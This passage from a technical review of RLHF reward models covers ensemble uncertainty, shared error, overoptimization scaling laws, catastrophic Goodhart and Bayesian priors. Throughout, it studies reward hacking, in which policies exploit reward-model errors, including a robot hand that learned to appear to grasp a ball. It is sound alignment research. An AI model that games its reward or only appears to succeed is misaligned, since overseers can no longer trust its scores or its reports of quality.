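The researchers add that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two responses are close, and to underestimate it far from the training data. A linear model shows how this could happen. Suppose five members give length a weight of 0.25, 0.275, 0.3, 0.325 and 0.35, and one response is $L$ units longer than the other but otherwise equal. The mean lead is $0.3L$ and the standard deviation is $0.035L$, so the mean minus the standard deviation is about $0.265L$. Both this and the minimum across members, $0.25L$, keep rising with length. Subtracting half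 the variance from the mean stops the growth, because the variance rises with the square of $L$, but only at 240 units, where the mean lead is 72 points. The members disagree about how much to reward length, but they all reward it, so their disagreement doesn't reflect the possibility that length should earn nothing.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on this limit. They write the score that member $j$ gives to a response as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error $e_j$. Suppose each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The error of the ensemble mean is $\bar{e} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$. Its variance adds up $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$,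 and divides the total by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Independent errors would give $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of members is the size of an independent ensemble that would do equally well:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. If the members have the same offset for each prompt, its expected value is

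$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

If their offsets differ, the differences add to $D$ without saying anything about the responses, which is another reason to centre the scores.

If the errors of five members each have unit variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of the mean's error is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. This is the variance expected from averaging $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent members. The expected disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The table shows results for other correlations.

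| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Effective members | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

In every row, the variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement add up to 1, the variance of a single member's error. Disagreement therefore leaves out the error that averaging doesn't remove. As the correlation rises, the ensemble gets less accurate but looks more certain. Adding members hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.6, even an infinite ensemble reduces the variance only as much as $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, independent members would.

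One cannot infer an ensemble's error from its disagreement either. Five members with independent errors, each with a variance of 0.4, would also have an expected disagreement of 0.32, but the variance of their mean's error would be 0.08 instead of 0.68.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions about the errors, no statistic calculated from the members' scores can identify the error they share. Adding a function $h$ of the prompt and response to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, changes the shared error by $h$ but leaves every score the same. This holds for any $h$ that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. If all five members score responses with lists 2 points higher, lists may really be 2 points better, or every member may overrate them by 2 points. Similarly, no number of ordinary comparisons could separate the rewards $R_A$ and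 $R_B$. Finding out whether the members share an error requires either such assumptions or information from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human judgments or answers that a program can check.

The variance of the mean's error also limits how much the ensemble overestimates the score of the response chosen by best-of-$n$ selection. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the average overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e})\ln n}$, leaving offsets aside. For 16 responses and five members whose errors have unit variance, this limit is 1.9 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.6 and 1.1 points if they are independent.

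### Measuring shared error in real reward models

Measuring these quantities requires the true quality of each response. Researchers seldom know it, so they often substitute the score of a stronger reward model. Afrin and Shihab show that this inflates the estimate of the shared error. If the substitute has an independent error with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting its score from each member's score puts the same error into every difference. This raises the estimated variance of the mean's error by $\tau^2$ but does not change the disagreement. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a substitute with unit error variance gave an estimate of 1.63. Using two substitutes with independent errors gave 0.62.

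However, independent substitutes are hard to find. The researchers compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as possible measures of quality. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

With that caution, their audits found that reward models shared much of their error. One audit tested an ensemble of four reward models (two DeBERTa models, one Gemma-based and one Mistral-based), using a Llama-based model to measure quality. The four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, whichever of two small language models had written the responses. The true number could be higher, since errors in the Llama-based model would count as shared. When selecting the best of 32 responses, the ensemble overrated its choice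 by 0.80 points for one language model and 0.69 for the other, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single DeBERTa model. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. A separate audit of two reward models estimated a correlation of about 0.65 between their errors.

School mathematics allowed a cleaner test because the answers can be checked. Five reward models scored 32 solutions per problem from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time. Picking the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, and the best single model gave 7.5%, but none of these differed reliably from the mean. Averaged over all possible choices of member, five models did beat one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

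Correlations of this size also occur outside reward models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors of about 15 models on four sets of estimation questions. The average correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, and errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. Choosing ensemble members from different developers therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

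Disagreement can still be informative when most of the error is shared. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that simulate users' answers to questions and found that the models shared 58% of their error variance. Disagreement still separated good estimates of a difference between two quantities from bad ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.16 lower for absolute levels. This doesn't contradict the proof by Afrin and Shihab, because hard questions may increase both shared and individual errors, in which case disagreement signals both. Only outside data can show whether that holds for a given ensemble. The better result for differences is encouraging for reward models, because selection depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

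### Comparing methods of estimating uncertainty

Ensembles of whole reward models are expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them. One trains several small scoring networks on a frozen language model. Another trains several low-rank adapters on the language model. A third trains a single model with DPO and randomly switches off parts of its last representation, so that each pass gives a slightly different reward. The fourth uses one linear scoring layer with a Gaussian prior and calculates the uncertainty by formula:

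$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\mathbf{h}_{x,y}^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{h}_{x,y}}, \qquad H = \sum_i \mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $1/\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight.

The formula gives the same answer as the initialization-spread calculation. With $\lambda = 1$, after $n$ copies of the training pair $(1, 3)$, the variance of the better but shorter response's lead is $1.6 + 0.4/(1 + 10n)$. It falls from 2.0 towards 1.6, the value for an ensemble with starting weights of variance 1. Here, though, the variance comes from a prior that the designer set. The ensemble methods in *RewardUQ* also penalize moving away from the random starting weights, which keeps the members apart and resembles randomized prior functions. They include a centring term like that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

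The study trained the models on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on *RewardBench*. Each method gives an interval around every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small scoring networks on one dataset.

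The size and initialization of the base model mattered more than the method. The base was either an ordinary Qwen3 language model, with up to 32 billion parameters, or a Skywork reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The two methods that freeze the base did much better when they started from a reward model. When they started from an ordinary language model, they did worse than the adapters and the DPO model, which can adjust the representation. Larger base models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

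Starting from a good base model unsurprisingly helps, because a frozen representation strongly affects what a scoring layer can learn. Improving the base model may therefore help more than refining the uncertainty method. However, the measure reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and the study did not test how reliable the estimates remain when a policy optimizes against them.

Starting from a trained reward model also limits what the uncertainty covers, because every member shares what that model learned from its 26 million comparisons, including its mistakes. The members can differ only on what the last few hundred thousand comparisons did not settle. None of the four methods combines different base models, so an inherited leaning, such as the one towards "Freedom" in Llama-based reward models, would barely show up in their estimates.

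## How optimization against a reward model exposes its errors

Benchmarks and uncertainty estimates usually describe how a reward model behaves on existing responses. But during optimization, the reward model's scores influence which responses the policy produces. An error in scoring a response that the policy almost never produces does no harm until training makes that response common.

### How selection finds overrated responses

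At the start of reinforcement learning, the policy usually produces responses much like those the labellers compared. The reward model is fairly accurate on them, so raising the score tends to raise quality too. As training continues, the policy starts to produce kinds of responses that few or no comparisons covered, and their scores depend mostly on the implicit prior. Some of these scores are too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel out, because training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer.

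*CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify.

Best-of-$n$ selection also favours overrated responses, although the policy never changes. Suppose that each response's score is its quality plus an independent error with a mean of zero, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is on average 2.5 points above the mean, half from quality and half from error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this overestimate the winner's curse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grew.

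A short calculation shows how far best-of-$n$ can move a policy. For any response, let $u$ be the probability that a fresh response from the policy scores no higher. If no two responses tie and each is individually very unlikely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such values has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

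For $n = 16$, the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ gives a KL divergence of about 1.84 between the best-of-$n$ policy and the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as it usually is for long answers.

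Best-of-16 also can't make any response more than 16 times as likely. An overrated response that the policy writes once in a billion attempts therefore remains very rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make that response the policy's usual answer.

### Measuring the rise and fall

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each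 proxy. Coste and colleagues later used the same design to test ensembles.

The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ set the initial gains, while $b$ and $b'$ determine how soon they turn into losses. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ would double that gain. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6. It then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

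$b'$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, while a single value of $a'$ fitted every size. Every proxy was trained on the same number of gold-labelled comparisons, so the improvement came from the networks and their pretraining. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model's inductive bias affects how much optimization it can withstand.

Training on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

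A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started with a higher score. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a given proxy score, so different methods can optimize by different amounts at the same KL divergence.

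At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score, so adding the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

### Extrapolation, noise and raters' mistakes

Several kinds of error can make a reward model's score rise faster than quality, and they behave differently under optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to extrapolation. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true for answers longer than those in its training data.

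A small model of this example reproduces their best-of-$n$ formula. Suppose the length $L$ of a policy's answers, in suitable units, varies normally with mean 0 and variance 1, and true quality is $L - L^2/4$, which peaks at $L = 2$. Near zero, each unit of length adds about one point of quality, so the reward model learns the score $L$. The ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the average length to some value $m$ at a KL divergence of $m^2/2$. The average score rises by $m$ and average quality by $m - m^2/4$. In terms of $d$,

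$$\text{score gain} = 1.41\,d, \qquad \text{quality gain} = d\,(1.41 - 0.5\,d).$$

Quality peaks at a KL divergence of 2 and is back where it started at 8, while the score keeps rising.

Independent noise has a milder effect. Suppose quality is $L$ and the score is $L + Z$, where $Z$ is an independent error with variance 1. Half of the KL then goes toward raising $Z$, so quality rises by $d$ instead of $1.41\,d$. The score overstates the improvement, but quality never falls. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, noise reduces the initial gain and extrapolation produces the $b$ term.

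If extrapolation causes the fall, penalizing unfamiliar responses should prevent it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested such a penalty on school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-$n$ selection, accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, but with the penalty it kept rising. In the robot study, choosing at random with a preference for high scores helped only modestly compared with always taking the highest.

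Labellers' mistakes are a third source of error. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model can predict such labels perfectly, even for the policy's latest behaviour, and still reward the wrong thing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic bias in the raters' state passes through the reward model into the policy. If the bias makes raters choose one of two equally good responses 55% of the time, optimization with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies that response's odds by about 7.4.

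More comparisons like those already in the training data average out label noise, and comparisons of the policy's new responses correct bad extrapolation. Neither corrects a bias that the raters share, because extra labels from them only make the reward model reproduce it more exactly. Experiments that use a gold model cannot detect this problem, just as they cannot detect errors that a whole ensemble shares with the gold model.

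### When a KL penalty fails

Developers use a KL penalty to limit the damage from these errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

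A policy can raise its average reward by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing a response with an enormous score. Suppose it scores above 1,000 once in every 1,000 responses, which adds at least 1 point to the average. If the original policy exceeded a score $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, the new policy's KL divergence from it is only about 0.013. If that probability was $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 0.99. When the enormous scores come from errors in the reward model, average quality may be no better than before, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

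If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has light tails but no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty provably raises the optimal policy's quality without bound.

To see which case applies, the researchers examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores were roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to normal, which indicates light tails. The researchers also searched for strings with extreme scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 and its average reward by less than 0.03. At the same KL divergence, best-of-$n$ selection could choose from more than a million responses.

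The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so it could have missed extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and reward models that rescale their last hidden state have such a bound, though it is high.

Light tails would prevent overoptimization if errors were independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality. In the length example above, the error is $L^2/4$, so the reward model overrates exactly those answers that have become too long. The score in that example is normally distributed, with no heavy tail, and quality still falls. A KL penalty can stop the policy before quality falls, but only if someone knows how strong to make it.

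### How much a set of comparisons can support

The right KL budget should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain from the KL budget $K$ and the number of comparisons $M$. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. Whatever method a developer uses, the average gain over the original policy satisfies

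$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy that ignores the rewards gets $\mu$ on average. To do better, a policy has to shift probability towards good responses, and an inequality from information theory limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The tightest limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$.

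The other argument is based on counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, whose expected reward remains $\mu$, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best strategy is therefore to pick the best response that appeared in the comparisons. The highest of $k$ independent normal values is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ above the mean, and substituting $k \approx 2pM$ gives the logarithm of $M$.

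Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among 774 responses and rank them all. Noisy labels change the law's constants but not its form.

Extra comparisons raise the ceiling very little because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With $p = 1$ and an unlimited KL budget, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Another 300,000 would add only 0.13.

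#### What inductive bias could add

The independence assumption rules out the generalization that makes reward models useful, such as raising the score of "certainly" after a labeller approves of "yes".

Suppose instead that quality is a weighted sum of ten features, and the reward model represents those features but has to learn their weights. A few hundred varied, noise-free comparisons would determine the weights closely enough to rank a million responses that nobody had compared. The best of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, whereas the ceiling with independent rewards and 300 comparisons is 3.6, even if every response suits every prompt. A good inductive bias can therefore beat the limit that depends on $M$, but not the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whose proof doesn't assume that different responses have independent rewards.

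A bad inductive bias can also make the result worse than the theory allows for. The theorem's lower bound uses a proxy that gives each response its correct expected reward given the data, so more optimization never reduces expected quality. The gain levels off as $K$ grows, but it does not fall as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Explaining a fall requires a reward model that extrapolates wrongly from the responses it was trained on.

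#### What the close fit shows

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then used each proxy to select among $n$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation across ten training sizes when the labels were noise-free, and 95% to 96% when they were noisy.

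None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so no comparison involved the test responses. If the independence assumption held literally, the comparisons would have been useless for choosing among those responses. All of the measured gain came from generalization. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts, so the theory takes the contribution of inductive bias as given rather than explaining it.

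The fit shows that returns diminish quickly. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in $M$ explained 57% of the variation and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%. Curves in $\ln M$ and $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which have nearly the same shape over this range of training sizes, explained 99.0% and 99.2%. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fit this proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

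Because the researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the data, they tested the shape of the law but not the height of the ceiling. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so the gains may partly come from a greater variety of subjects. They also used the gold reward to find the best $n$ for each proxy, which a developer with only a proxy could not do. Under the theory, the KL budget should be about $\ln(pM)$, but nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model.

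### Accurate judges that train worse policies

All these experiments used reward models that output a score directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied models that judge pairs of stories by generating text. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from votes for stories on Reddit. The researchers used each judge to train story-writing policies with up to 8 billion parameters. They repeatedly sampled new pairs of stories from the current policy and trained it with DPO on the judge's choices.

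At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. After the peak, ratings fell by an average of 130 points for policies trained by reasoning judges and 60 points for those trained by verdict-only judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

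The results suggest that training can make a judge more accurate on familiar stories while making its verdicts a worse guide for optimization. They don't show that reasoning is the cause, because the reasoning and verdict-only judges were also trained differently. The gold judge gave only verdicts and came from the same model family, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. A different judge preferred the policies trained against the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

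### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

If errors grow because the policy's responses move away from those in the original comparisons, labellers can compare the new responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances in $d$ add up, splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $b'd\ln k$. The new comparisons reduce the loss from extrapolation but do not change the effect of noise.

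Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of reward model and policy training, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxy reward models and policies. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest, because policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

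Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to adapt the reward model without new labels. They gave more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy $\pi_i$ was more likely to write than the original policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+|x)\,\pi_i(y^-|x)}{\pi_1(y^+|x)\,\pi_1(y^-|x)}.$$

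Reweighting can help when the network is too limited to match the true reward everywhere. In one illustration, a network with only four hidden units could fit the reward well near the original policy or near the new one, but not both. Reweighting shifted its accuracy from the original policy to the new one. But reweighting a finite dataset can't provide evidence about kinds of responses the dataset doesn't contain.

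On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages of this method, compared with 62.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage keeps the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

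The weights probably contributed little, because the researchers raised the ratio $w$ to the power 0.001 to keep a few comparisons from dominating. Even a pair that the new policy is a million times more likely to write then counts only about 1.4% more. Some of the remaining improvement may come from training a new reward model at each stage.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model information about the policy's hidden states as they change during training, to help it adapt quickly enough that the policy can't keep exploiting the same error. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

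### Whether cautious early training helps

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that reward hacking increased when they kept the policy closer to familiar behaviour from the start, a precaution developers might take to reduce it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on existing preference data with DPO at three levels of caution, set by the coefficient $\beta$. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models and measured its accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of reward hacking rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

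Some researchers argue that cautious training makes the policy's responses less varied, which directs later optimization towards the reward models' weaknesses, but their measurements give little support for this. The three policies had nearly the same entropy, a measure of variety, before the second stage, and the most cautious one became slightly more varied during it. Their proof also shows that entropy should rise with $\beta$, the opposite of what the explanation requires.

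The measure of hacking is unreliable. It compares how much the reward and accuracy have grown, each relative to its starting value, and adds up the difference only over periods when the reward grew faster. Most of the time, accuracy grew faster. In the least cautious run, the difference reached −3 million, probably because accuracy started at zero and the calculation divided by a tiny constant. The researchers increased the second-stage KL penalty along with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their early training.

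## Attempts to replace the implicit prior with a chosen one

Fresh comparisons and KL penalties limit the damage when a reward model extrapolates badly, but they leave its implicit prior in place. Ramachandran and Amir chose their prior, for example by assuming that neighbouring states have related rewards. Choosing a prior is much harder for a reward model with billions of weights that can score any text. Researchers have tried to build chosen assumptions into the weights, the features the model may use, and plain English descriptions of what people want.

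### Gaussian priors over weights

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over its weights $w$, usually an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each one. It then averages the predictions of all weight settings according to their posterior probability:

$$p(y|x, D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is an alternative that takes less computation because it uses only the most probable setting of the weights. With a Gaussian prior, MAP estimation is ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared weights.

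The Gaussian prior over weights has an explicit variance, but its implications for rewards aren't explicit because they depend on how the network maps weights to functions, as they do with random initialization. Designers can't tell from a variance of 1 whether a large reward model will score long answers above short ones. They also can't use the prior to express a belief that correctness matters more than confidence, because no single weight represents correctness.

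### Features that never varied in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a Gaussian prior can also make predictions worse on unfamiliar inputs. In their images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The first-layer weights that multiply these pixels therefore have no effect on how well the network fits the training data. Their posterior is identical to their prior, so each network in the Bayesian average has random values for them. If noise lights up the corners of a test image, these random weights pass the noise on to the next layer. The MAP estimate sets the same weights to zero, where the prior is highest, so the noise has no effect.

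The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

A Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on ordinary test photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP. The researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is very accurate, so a crude approximation doesn't explain this result. The method takes so much computation that they could test only small networks. Ensembles of MAP networks mostly avoided the problem, because the undetermined weights are near zero in every member.

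Averaging over the prior can reward a feature for which there is no evidence. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from familiar features plus $wc$, where $c$ is the strength of a feature that was absent in training and $w$ still has its prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the MAP estimate, $w = 0$ and the unit outputs 1 for any $c$. Averaged over the prior, it outputs 1.76 when $c = 3$ and 4.5 when $c = 10$, because the ReLU cuts off negative values and keeps positive ones. If the unit adds to the reward, the average score grows with $c$, and optimization will push the policy towards the feature.

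A linear scoring layer on fixed features largely avoids this problem. Positive and negative weights cancel, so the unfamiliar feature widens the spread of scores without moving their mean. Izmailov and colleagues also note that models linear in their parameters are usually safe.

Preference data leave more weights undetermined than labelled images do. In a linear scoring layer, a feature affects the Bradley-Terry loss only when it differs between the two responses in a pair. If both responses are always in the language of the prompt, the weight for "written in French" keeps its prior even when half the dataset is French. The comparisons then can't determine how a French response should score against an English one.

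Setting such a weight to zero is also an assumption, because it treats any feature that never varied in training as irrelevant. That is correct for noise in the corner of an image but not for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava because it stayed uncertain about the penalty and planned for the worst case. Uncertainty about these weights can therefore help a cautious planner, even though it makes a Bayesian average worse.

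Izmailov and colleagues tried to fix the prior by giving the first layer's weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Under this prior, weights vary little in directions where the inputs vary little, which encodes the assumption that those directions are irrelevant. Accuracy on corrupted images improved substantially, but the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP on images with altered contrast.

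### Laplace approximations and the width of the prior

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a cheap approximation of the posterior to reward models. They first trained an ordinary reward model with low-rank adapters. A Laplace approximation then treats the posterior over the adapter weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained values, with a covariance $S$ that depends on how sharply the training loss curves around them. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of a response's score with respect to those weights, the variance of the score is

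$$\Lambda(x,y) = \mathbf{g}^\top S\, \mathbf{g}, \qquad S = (C + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $C$ is the curvature and $1/\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight. The researchers subtracted a multiple of either $\Lambda$ or its square root from the score.

The prior is centred on adapter weights of zero, where the network below the scoring layer is the same as the base model. It therefore favours reward models that stay close to their base model, so it does not correct a leaning towards "Love" or "Freedom" that the base model already has.

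The test used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 70-million-parameter proxy, and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In best-of-$n$ selection with the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as $n$ grew. Penalizing uncertainty gave considerably better results, and the two penalties performed similarly. The experiment tested unfamiliar inputs only indirectly, through the unusual responses that strong selection picks out. The penalty grew as selection became stronger, which is consistent with those responses being less familiar.

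How much such a penalty helps depends on the width of the prior, and the training pairs can't determine the right width. In the quality-and-length example, suppose the training pairs have fixed their own lead at exactly 1 point, so the length weight has a mean of 0.3. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the length weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.32, and subtracting one standard deviation removes the whole reward for a response that is longer but otherwise equal. With a prior variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.03, and about 90% of that reward remains.

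*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats Laplace methods as earlier work. Its reward model infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied at test time, so a user can change the model's preferences without retraining it.

### Random functions as priors

Randomized prior functions build the prior into an ensemble. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Where the data determine the answer, the trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one. Elsewhere it need not compensate, so the members' predictions still differ.

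Adding fixed random weights to a linear scoring layer lets the designer choose their spread instead of accepting a default. Adding weights with a standard deviation of 1 has the same effect as starting training from weights of that size. It would restore the disagreement about the better but shorter response that nearly vanished when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01.

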